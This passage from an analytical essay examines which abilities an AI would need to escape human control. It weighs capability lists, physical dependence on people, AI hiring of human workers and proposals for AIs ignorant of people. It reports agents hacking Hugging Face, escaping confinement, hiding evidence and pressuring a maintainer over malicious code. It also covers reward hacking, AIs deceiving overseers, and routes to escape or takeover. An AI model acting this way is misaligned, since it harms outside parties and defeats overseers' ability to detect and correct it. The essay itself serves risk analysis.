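| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself, how people can modify it and where it is running | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Getting people to believe or do things | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making and maintaining copies or variants of itself | Yes | Yes |
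| Scheming | Finding ways to reach goals that involve evading oversight | Yes | No |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it | No | Yes |
| AI development | Modifying itself or building more capable AI systems | Yes | No |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Developing and using cyberweapons | Yes | No |
| General R&D | Doing research and developing technology in many fields | Yes | No |

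The 2026 list is explicitly a selection, so experts haven't necessarily dismissed the capabilities it omits. That edition still treats offensive cyber capabilities as relevant, because an AI could use them to stop people from regaining control. But the 2026 list is less technical than the 2025 list. Deception, theory of mind and persuasion all depend directly on a human model, meaning whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people think, want, approve or do. An AI that excelled at mathematics and hacking but had no grasp of people would therefore lack three of the seven capabilities in the 2026 list, compared with three of the ten in the 2025 list.

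Counting entries doesn't show whether such a system could escape. The 2025 edition reports "no consensus" on which combinations of capability levels would suffice, and the 2026 edition repeats that experts disagree. There may be no general answer, partly because, according to the 2025 edition, the minimum capabilities needed depend on the safeguards and on what the system can reach, so they rise as safeguards improve. The 2025 edition adds that some capabilities, such as AI development, can enable others, which is Bostrom's conversion argument in brief. A gap in the profile may therefore be temporary.

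Researchers also mean different things by loss of control. Stix and colleagues found that some definitions require an AI more intelligent than people, or a superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. An AI might need only skill with computers and a careless operator to cause a deviation, but nobody has shown how it could cause a strict loss of control without several abilities from the lists.

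The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that, in the severe scenarios it considers, an AI would need to combine several capabilities over long periods and outside the laboratory. When it was published in February 2026, it judged that existing systems could not do this, as they often lost track of longer tasks or could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) also considers current capabilities insufficient for loss of control, though it finds growing evidence of the relevant capabilities. But it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this, so it isn't a new assessment of the models that caused trouble over the summer.

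### Does the strongest or the weakest ability decide?

Two imaginary systems illustrate why it matters how abilities combine. System A scores 9 out of 10 in reasoning, 8 in hacking, 2 in persuasion and 1 in physical action. System B scores 5 in each, so both average 5. These scores are invented, and nothing calculated from them estimates how dangerous a real system would be.

If escape requires all four abilities and none can replace another, a system's overall score is that of its weakest ability. A gets 1 and B gets 5, so B, whose abilities are even, is more dangerous. If any one ability is enough, the overall score is that of the strongest. A then gets 9 and B still gets 5, so A is more dangerous.

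Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. The power mean, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies to test scores, covers the whole range. It is an average with an adjustable exponent p, and the lower p is, the more the weak abilities count. For A with p = −1, the reciprocals of the four scores, 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/2 + 1/1, add up to about 1.74. Dividing by 4 and taking the reciprocal gives 2.3. With p = 2, the squares of the scores add up to 150, their average is 37.5, and the square root of that is 6.1.

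| How abilities combine | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest ability decides | 1 | 5 |
| p = −1 | 2.3 | 5 |
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | 5 | 5 |
| p = 2 | 6.1 | 5 |
| Strongest ability decides | 9 | 5 |

B's score is the same for every p, because all its abilities are equal. So among systems with the same average ability, uneven ones are less dangerous when p is below 1 and more dangerous when p is above 1. Morris and colleagues claim that a jagged system is less likely to escape because it lacks broad competence, but this depends on p being below 1.

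The exponent also determines which improvements should worry people. Suppose A gains two points in physical action, rising from 1 to 3. With p = −1, its total rises from 2.3 to 3.7, while two extra points in hacking would hardly change it. With p = 2, the two points in hacking would raise the total to 6.8, compared with 6.3 for the two in physical action. If weak abilities hold systems back, rising scores in mathematics or code are a poor measure of the danger, and people should track the systems' weakest abilities instead.

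Like the jaggedness index, the power mean treats all abilities alike. In practice, only some abilities can substitute for each other. A system that needs money might steal it, earn it or persuade someone to give it, but persuasion won't make faulty code run.

It is more realistic to consider each route to escape separately. A system's score on a route is its score on the weakest ability that route requires, but the system can choose its best route. Suppose one route needs reasoning and hacking, and another also needs persuasion. A's weakest ability is hacking on the first route, at 8, and persuasion on the second, at 2. A will choose the first, so it scores 8 and is more dangerous than B, which scores 5 on either. If better computer security closes the first route, A drops to 2 and B becomes more dangerous, although neither system's abilities have changed. Conversion could undo this protection.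 If A used its hacking to steal money and paid someone with a persuasion score of 6 to do the persuading, its score on the second route would rise from 2 to 6.

### Two incidents from July 2026

In July, AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to the Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that agents had hacked parts of its own systems, in one case escaping the environment meant to confine them. The agents used technical skill to do all this. Many tried to hide the evidence, but OpenAI found little sign that they tried to thwart human reviewers.

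In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and pressured its maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

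Both incidents fit the idea that the abilities an AI needs depend on the route it takes. The OpenAI agents could reach Hugging Face's systems without anyone's approval, so any weakness they had in dealing with people didn't matter. The agent in AISI's test chose a route that depended on a person's decision, and its technical skill could not make up for the refusal.

They are much weaker evidence about how capable the agents were at dealing with people. The maintainer may have refused because the agent was unconvincing, or because the code was so plainly harmful that no one could have made a good case for it. One failure also doesn't rule out a high success rate. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

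The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. People can also only report the incidents they discover, so an attempt that fooled everyone would be missing from the record. The Hugging Face case shows that technical skill can be enough to get agents into an outside organisation's systems, but not that this would be enough to stay outside human control. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it.

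A group of AI agents can do things that none of its members could do alone, so an analysis based on one system's profile can miss some of what the group can do. The 700 agents in the OpenAI group exchanged messages and cooperated. In AISI's test, some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Copies of one model share most of its weaknesses, so adding more copies won't make up for every missing ability. But a larger group can try more routes at once, and a system that remembers nothing between tasks can rely on notes left by others.

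### Is ability the same as power?

Some critics reject the assumption behind these lists, that enough ability would bring power. Bostrom argues that people dominate other animals because of slightly better mental faculties, which suggests that much greater intelligence would bring extreme power. In a review of his book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that brain size had increased much more before humans appeared, without any such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligent machine and a person to a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if they were more like an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice.

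The usual reply is that human power comes from ability combined with culture. Participants in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that our intelligence is only a little above the level needed to accumulate knowledge over generations, and that the rest of our power came from languages, writing and technology. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that cognitive abilities give people the power to transform the world when combined with the culture and technology they inherit. This answers Davis's point about earlier brains, because those animals had no recorded knowledge to draw on. Language models start with a large part of the human written record, but without the hands, institutions or legal standing that people also inherit.

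Narayanan and Kapoor develop the objection by defining power as the ability to modify one's environment. They point out that modern people have far more of it than their distant ancestors, although their biology is almost the same. They divide the path to disaster into two steps. First, rising capability gives an AI power, and then that power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems may access and do. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt this and try to make powerful systems share human aims.

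Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The recent experiments in which AI beat elite debaters and professional fundraisers don't refute the prediction about persuasion, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion and many give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to earlier tests. Approving malicious code is against a maintainer's own interests, so the refusal in AISI's test fits their prediction, but it is only one case.

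An AI's abilities are distinct from its power, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reflects this distinction in its three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. A model with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if their abilities are identical.

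But it is less clear that people will keep ability and power separate. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in more important settings and to give it wider permissions. If companies give more capable systems more access because they are more useful, those systems will gain power without having to escape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have an incentive to control AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can strengthen this incentive. Their argument seems more likely to hold for systems that fail often and visibly than for ones that work well nearly all the time.

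Some abilities also let an AI gain access that nobody granted it. The OpenAI agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems but hacked their way in. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that defenders will have AI too, and that people working with AI may remain a match for AI alone. Whether they do will depend on the ability. Mathematical ability gives a system no power until someone acts on its results or connects the system to a machine, so limiting permissions should work well there. Limiting permissions is least reliable against hacking and social manipulation, because a system would use these abilities to get around the limits.

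## Does weakness in perception and physical action keep an AI dependent on people?

An AI that had hacked or persuaded its way out of its developer's control would still run on chips that people make, in buildings that people power and repair. This dependence gives people leverage over it, but only if they notice that something is wrong and can stop working for it. That leverage weakens as robots improve.

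Because of this dependence, Morris and colleagues think a specialist AI with gaps in its abilities "arguably" poses a lower risk of loss of control than an evenly capable agent, though they have not tested the idea. Their caution is justified, because a person can carry out one step of a plan without understanding the rest. For example, a courier who moves a box of hard drives from one address to another does physical work the AI cannot do, but does not oversee the plan.

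An AI also depends on people for its upkeep. Yamakawa (2024), in a preprint on the long-term survival of AI, regards the ability to maintain oneself in the physical world as fundamentally different from intellectual ability. A system could far surpass people at mathematics, hacking and persuasion but still stop working when a cooling pump fails.

### What an AI needs from the physical world

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, describes the end of this dependence in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to maintain the power supply, computers and buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres and power stations.

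Robots do only fragments of this work today. The table draws on Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, and on City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*, a report from a Shanghai trade fair. The entry on chips follows the journalist Timothy B. Lee in his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

| Need | Work involved | What machines do now |
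|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Running and repairing power stations and lines | Robots inspect infrastructure in remote places |
| Working servers | Replacing parts and cables | Robots install memory cards in one Shanghai factory, but none had tried to cable the inside of a PC case by February 2026 |
| Buildings | Construction and repair | Specialised robots do single steps, such as bricklaying or surveying |
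| New chips | Mining, making wafers, etching circuits | Machines probably do most routine factory work, but people repair and adjust them |

Lee's doubts about chips concern knowledge as much as physical work. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that are hard to write down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She also thinks that more intelligent systems could work out how to do new tasks by reading and experimenting.

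A server that loses electricity stops as soon as its backup power runs out, but it may run for years after its manufacturer stops making chips. People who run data centres and power stations could therefore stop an AI quickly, while chipmakers could mainly stop it from growing.

### What robots could do in 2026

Robots navigate well, and they deliver food in several cities and carry goods through warehouses. Handling objects is harder. Rivière and Denain found that robots did it commercially mostly where the task was simple and the company could design the surroundings to suit the robot. Roboticists told them that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Assembling IKEA furniture was still at an early research stage. In the closest demonstration, a robot positioned planks of a single type while a person drove all the screws.

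Humanoid robots improved at some factory jobs during the year. Xiaomi claims that its robot's success rate at feeding nuts to a car production line rose from 90.2 to 98 per cent in four months, compared with about 99 per cent for people. As Chip.pl pointed out in *Robot awansował z praktykanta* (2026), that could still mean nearly eight failures in an eight-hour shift, compared with about four for a person. Humanoids can also be slower. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, those in a Chinese car-parts factory take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15.

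A robot that works well at one task may fail when the task changes. A humanoid at a BMW plant in South Carolina loaded 90,000 metal parts over eleven months but never did anything else. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a different part or position is enough to slow or stop such machines. *X2Real* (2026) measured this effect in simulation by testing four robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The best policy, built by the researchers themselves, completed 53.9 per cent of its tasks in familiar conditions and 34.3 per cent in unfamiliar ones. The policies often had almost no success at plugging in a charger or driving a screw, and any robot that repaired servers would need similar skills.

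Other tests also show that success in controlled conditions is a poor guide to success elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives robots' success rate as 89.4 per cent on a simulated manipulation benchmark but only 12 per cent on household tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 42 simulated and 18 real-world tasks, describes existing policies as not very robust outside controlled settings. But the battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids insert connectors on flexible cables, a notoriously difficult job for robots, at human speed and with 99 per cent reliability.

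### When dependence gives people leverage

People can use an AI's dependence against it only if they notice that the AI is working against them, agree to stop it and can withhold something it needs. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky describes how each of these conditions could fail. He assumes, for the sake of argument, a huge number of AIs with roughly human research and planning skills, all cooperating against people.

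These AIs might fake the signs of ordinary work while secretly using a company's servers for their own ends. If people saw a group of AIs gathering resources, they might disagree about how serious the threat was. If they tried to switch the AIs off, the AIs might be spread over many sites, some legally owned by their human allies. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because a conflict with AIs, like a revolution, could turn from quiet to open fighting very quickly. His scenario requires skill at deception and planning, so a system that was bad at both would be much easier to catch, whether or not it could act physically.

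People's leverage also depends on how many of them the AI needs. Suppose 100 million people have the skills to keep AI systems running. If the systems need 20 million of them, they will be short of workers once more than 80 million refuse. If automation reduces the need to 1,000, nearly all of the 100 million have to refuse. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She worries about that number falling to thousands or hundreds, when a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep the systems running. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher because so much of the remaining work is scattered. For example, a mine in Chile needs someone on site even if robots do 99 per cent of the job.

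Those people also have more leverage if their skills are rare. If only 1,000 people in the world can repair a certain machine, each of them has considerable leverage, but a worker has very little if anyone could do the job by following instructions through an earpiece. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, with willing people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them.

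People can also depend on an AI, which can make them unwilling to use their leverage over it. For example, a hospital might rely on an AI to schedule its staff and order its drugs. The AI needs the hospital's electricity, and the hospital could cut it off immediately, but doing so might put patients at risk. Karnofsky expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, so this dependence could grow even while AIs still needed people for everything physical. The hospital can reduce the risk to patients from switching the AI off by keeping staff who can do the work themselves.

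### Hiring the missing hands

Karnofsky's main answer to the argument from dependence is that AIs without bodies could recruit people. They could earn money, for example by trading, and get people to rent property and servers for them by paying or deceiving them. He compares these AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and he thinks we should worry about such a population. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, similarly argues that an agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects.

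AI agents have already hired people. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers, although Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer. Luna also made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

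Agents can also post jobs on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. According to Semafor, one agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings publicly visible on one day in February, which had a median pay of $25 per worker. About a third of the listings came through software connections instead of the website, though a person could have been behind any of them.

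The market was thin, with only 37 listings marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling a place. A reporter who spent two days looking for work there earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent*, 2026). *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues that researchers need to repeat the measurements on other platforms and over time before generalising.

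Mehta and Deshkumar also found that the site's data labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used a software connection, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether they were working for a person or an AI. This finding matters more for control, because people can't withdraw their help from an AI if they don't know they are giving it. An AI that hires workers is therefore as dependent on people as before, but those people are now strangers who each see one small task rather than staff who supervise the AI.

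Poor perception makes it harder for an AI to use hired workers, because it has to check their work. If a worker sends a photograph as proof that a machine is connected, a system that misreads pictures may pay for a job that nobody did. It could hire a second person to check the first, but that costs money and adds another person who could become suspicious.

An AI could not use a job site to hire the tens of millions of people who keep AI systems running, but it might not need to hire them. Electricity companies and chipmakers already sell to paying customers. With money and a human ally to sign the contracts, an AI could buy what those people produce until somebody discovered who the customer was and cut it off. Physical weakness is therefore much less of a safeguard than it first appears against systems that are good at earning money or dealing with people, though it is a better safeguard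 against a specialist that is poor at both.

### Harm that the system does not notice

The weakness in perception and physical action that keeps an AI dependent on people can also make it dangerous. For example, a robot in a data centre might pull out the wrong cable because it misjudged which one was in front. It may still reason perfectly about the repair and report that the job is done. Someone who reads only the report wouldn't learn about the mistake, because the robot didn't notice it.

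Robots often get partway through a task and fail. In *X2Real*, one policy completed fewer than 5 per cent of its tasks in familiar conditions, although its average score for partial progress was 34. A half-finished task can be worse than one never started, for instance if the robot has removed a part and can't put it back. *Foresight* (2026) uses a separate program to detect when a robot is failing. In its trials with real robot arms, success rates ranged from 8 per cent on a precise task with Lego to 65 per cent on arranging objects.

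Companies limit the damage by separating robots from people or by having the robots ask for help. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which picks and stows warehouse items, works in an area without people and calls for a person in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. But a robot can only ask for help with problems it detects, so better perception would make robots safer to work beside, while also making them less dependent on people.

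### What would end the dependence?

General-purpose robots that could learn unfamiliar jobs and repair one another would remove most of this dependence. How soon they arrive depends partly on whether today's robots are limited more by their software or by their bodies. Cotra leans towards software, in which case an update could make many existing robots much more useful at once. Lee thinks robots' hands and balance are still much worse than ours, and he expects durability and repair costs to be just as serious an obstacle. A robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn-out motor can't replace a long-term human worker.

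Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly from a low base. City News Service cites a count of nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. If makers ship 50,000 in 2026 and double that every year, the cumulative total will pass 100 million in 2036. Doubling every year for a decade is a big assumption, and individual plans are much smaller. One of the largest factory orders for the British company Humanoid covers 1,000 to 2,000 robots by 2032, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026).

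Robots may not be the only way for an AI to end its dependence on people. Cotra thinks that very intelligent systems could direct laboratory research into tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this might take decades. Morris and colleagues expect AI's uneven cognitive profiles to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever abilities it lacked.

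Cotra considers a self-sufficient AI population more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. But an AI could escape control much earlier than it could become self-sufficient. Cotra points out that AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too, but that they might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work. Dependence on people is therefore better protection against extinction than against loss of control.

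Lee would expect AI self-sufficiency sooner if humanoid robots quickly became cheap, numerous and easy to repair, even if their hands were still clumsy. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stalled over the next couple of years. She also wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people it still needs.

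## Would an AI that understood people poorly be safer?

An AI without a body can hire people to work for it, but only if it can predict them well enough to win their trust or avoid their suspicion. Some alignment researchers have therefore proposed systems that are excellent at physics or engineering and have almost no model of how people think. Such a system would be a poor liar, so people could trust its work more when it looked right to them. However, it would also struggle to work out what they wanted. The proposal also fits the leading models of 2026 badly, because they already know a great deal about people. When these models misbehave, they often seem to know that nobody wanted them to.

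### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one such system in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out one limited command after another. A behaviorist genie could study materials and machines in any depth, but it could model minds only by methods on an approved list. Yudkowsky compares it to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads.

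Yudkowsky hopes that the restriction would ease several problems at once:

- The AI would be worse at deceiving and manipulating its programmers.
- It would find it harder to improve itself, because that takes some understanding of its own mind.
- It would be less likely to commit "mindcrime", Bostrom's term for mistreating beings that exist only inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person in pain might itself feel pain.
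- It would not model hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, whose imagined threats might influence it.

He doesn't expect ignorance of minds to make a genie safe by itself. Its makers would still have to solve most other control problems, including how to get it to accept correction. But he thinks an AI that understood only technology could still change the world's prospects. He sees few other restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it useless.

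The entry outlines two designs. In one, the AI monitors its own reasoning, notices when it is about to model a mind and switches to an approved, simpler method. In the other, the developers use only algorithms they understand, prevent the AI from improving itself and approve each new subject it studies.

The self-monitoring design needs a reliable way to tell when the AI is modelling a person, which is difficult because most data about the world reflects people in some way. Demand on a power grid, for example, falls at night and jumps at half-time in a cup final, and any good explanation of this involves people. To rule out mindcrime, the makers would also need a test for whether a computation amounts to a person. The test would need to have no loopholes but still allow enough harmless computations for the AI to do its work. The restriction would also have to survive any changes the AI made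 to itself. Human approval avoids some of these difficulties but is slow. If an AI needed approval to model people in a new area every second, it would send its monitors 86,400 requests a day.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, posted two objections under the Arbital entry. He would find it "shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought this would require exceptionally good coordination and the failure of every other reasonable approach to controlling AI. He also doubted that the restriction would help much. If an AI stays under control only until it starts thinking about people, he argued, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble some other way.

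His doubt about people's willingness has held up well. Developers trained their leading systems on human writing, and those systems now out-argue champion debaters. His other objection is less conclusive. Not understanding people would not fix an AI's bad aims, but an AI that can't predict its overseers is easier to catch, which gives them more time to find the fault.

### Why approval is weaker evidence from a system that knows people

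Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, offer a reason for keeping an AI ignorant of people that applies even if the AI never tries to deceive anyone. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its makers first test it on invented cities, some outlandish, and review the results. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures.

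The makers' trust in these designs should depend on what the system knows. If it knows about tunnels and timetables but not about reviewers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found features that win approval without improving the transport. Reviewers can't easily detect such features, because they check the design with the same judgement the system has learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant want an independent audit, a check by a judge whose weaknesses the system has not learned.

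Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter:

P(good | looks good) = P(good) × P(looks good | good) / P(looks good)

Here P(looks good) covers good and bad designs together. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all designs are good, and that a good design looks good to reviewers with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.05. Suppose also that if the system has learned what impresses people, the probability for a bad design rises to 0.5. For 1,000 designs, the results are as follows.

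| | System ignorant of people | System that has learned what impresses them |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that look good | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Bad designs that look good | 25 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| All designs that look good | 475 | 700 |
| Chance that a good-looking design is good | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The reviewers approve good designs as often as before, but their approval is now much weaker evidence that a design is good. A good design is 18 times as likely as a bad one to win approval when the designs come from the ignorant system, but only 1.8 times as likely when they come from the other system.

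This calculation assumes that both systems produce equally good work, though the one that understands people should design better transit for passengers. But to bring the figure back up to 0.95, about 91 per cent of that system's designs would have to be good, instead of 50 per cent.

Adding an independent check would be easier. Suppose the makers put the 700 approved designs through a traffic simulation that passes 90 per cent of good designs and 5 per cent of bad ones, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. About 405 good designs and 12 or 13 bad ones would pass, so a design that passed both checks would have a 97 per cent chance of being good. A proof checker can do the same job in mathematics. Where such a check exists, the system's knowledge of people matters much less, unless the system has also learned the check's weaknesses.

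An AI that understood people poorly could still produce bad designs that fool reviewers. When reviewers reject a design, the makers will probably adjust the system and try again, which favours whichever version gets past them. If every version produced only bad designs, each with a 5 per cent chance of fooling the reviewers, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 40 per cent. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system with a human model, which can aim for approval every time it runs.

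Training can also teach a system to fool people without giving it any understanding of them. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, Rogero (2026) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball. It learned instead to hover in front of the ball, which looked like success to the person watching. The claw had no real model of people, but training strengthened whatever movements won approval. To get the full benefit of an independent audit, developers would therefore have to keep the reviewers' judgement out of training, as well as facts about people.

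In a more recent example, OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality and built a program to stand in for human taste by scoring how well the chatbot's answers fitted that personality. The program happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning them. The goblins were easy to spot, but Kumar and Garrabrant are more worried about flaws that a system learns precisely because reviewers don't notice them.

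### Bugs, threats and manipulation

An AI that knows what people value could also do more damage if its makers built it incorrectly. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a programming error that reverses the sign of a system's goal, so that it minimises what it should maximise. With this error, a puzzle-solving system would avoid solving puzzles, whereas a system with a detailed account of human values would work against those values. Even if a system pursued the right values, an outsider might coerce it by threatening what it cared about.

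A smaller error is enough to produce manipulation. A system that can predict which of two reports will reassure an inspector could mislead that inspector just by choosing its reports for their effect. Kumar and Garrabrant describe systems that model people as very close in design to systems that manipulate them, so a system meant to do one could easily end up doing the other. A good psychological model would also help a system guess which loopholes its overseers had missed and how they would react to odd behaviour.

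They add that a system built to predict people might develop parts that act like people, with goals of their own, but they consider the extra risk small. They don't estimate how likely any of these failures is, and they say their arguments are not meant to be decisive. They claim that the very worst outcomes of a bug depend on information about people, so a system without this information is less likely to cause those outcomes.

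### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a plan for building such a system with modern machine learning, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything else. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, assesses the plan on four questions.

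| Question | Assessment of STEM AI |
|---|---|
| Outer alignment: would people like a system that pursued its training objective perfectly? | Probably not, since the best possible problem-solver might have reasons to work against people |
| Inner alignment: would training produce a system that pursues that objective? | Unclear, since a system that thinks only about science could still create another that thinks about people |
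| Training competitiveness: could a leading team train it without losing its lead? | Depends on how well machine learning handles science compared with language or robotics |
| Performance competitiveness: could it do the work people want from AI? | Possibly, if they mainly want scientific and technological advances |

Hubinger thinks STEM AI might be safe despite failing on outer alignment, as long as it never develops in practice the harmful behaviour that a perfect problem-solver would show. Developers might prevent that behaviour by ruling out any internal search for the best way to reach a goal, or by requiring every such search to be "myopic", so that the system judges an output by a fixed standard and not by its consequences. He expects both to be easier in a system that doesn't model people, because modelling an agent may make a system more like an agent itself.

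Hubinger also says that STEM AI, unlike his other ten proposals, can't help with alignment, because its safety depends on never thinking about people or what they want. It might invent technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making that AI any safer. Developers could use it for projects that might help with alignment, such as simulating a whole human brain, but he doubts how far this would solve the problem.

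Developments in AI since 2020 have made the plan look less practical. The strongest general systems in mathematics are language models, which learned from human writing. AlphaFold didn't learn from human writing, but it addresses a single scientific problem, and a general scientist needs a much wider range of skills. A team that gave up human writing today would start far behind its rivals.

### The Garrabrant–Shah debate

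In 2021, Garrabrant discussed human models with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. By then, his main reason for avoiding such models had changed to one about what overseers might be able to see inside a system.

Garrabrant thought that with twenty years of work, people might learn to tell whether a superintelligent system was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was doing so honestly or to manipulate them, since both would involve predicting how the same people would react. He reasoned that if overseers can reliably detect only whether a system is thinking about people, they should forbid all such thinking, even though this would rule out many harmless thoughts.

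Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that has good reasons to think about people. But he was more hopeful about detecting it, for example by looking inside a model for signs of deception or by testing what it would have done in other circumstances. He also thought a system's knowledge of people would depend mainly on its task, so a physics system would need little of it compared with a sales system.

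Garrabrant pointed out that overseeing a system gives it information about people, and the discussion changed Shah's mind on this. Overseers can reward a system only for its results, such as a correct prediction in physics, which may have very little to do with people. They can also give feedback on its reasoning. Shah accepted that such feedback probably can't be independent of people, so the system would learn about its overseers from it. He guessed that this might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, but admitted that he had made the number up. For a sales system, the increase might be 1 per cent.

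Developers who want a system to remain ignorant of people therefore have to give up some oversight of how it reasons. Without human feedback on its reasoning, the system would have to discover good reasoning largely by trial and error and might settle on methods that people can't understand. With that feedback, it would learn to reason in more familiar ways but would also learn about the people who provide the feedback. Garrabrant saw these as different kinds of risk and was not sure which was greater. He wanted researchers to work on both because no existing approach satisfied him.

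Shah preferred oversight, and thought a leading approach based on human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as a plan to rely on science-only AI. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Developers can do this without keeping a system completely ignorant of people.

He also argued that ignorance would offer less protection as systems became more capable. A system that was slightly better than people at science but knew nothing about them probably couldn't trick them. A vastly more capable one might want more resources, discover that people controlled them, and quickly learn enough to deceive those people. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on ignorance forever. An audience member added that a system that understood agents in general might attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human. Garrabrant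 thought this general knowledge was already frightening, though less so than knowledge of people.

Garrabrant's line could be useful for a system that developers have kept away from human data from the start. It is of little use for a language model, which can hardly process a request without modeling the person who wrote it. Unless developers can remove what these models have already learned about people, control depends on the distinction that Garrabrant thought overseers would never be able to make.

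### Does following instructions require understanding people?

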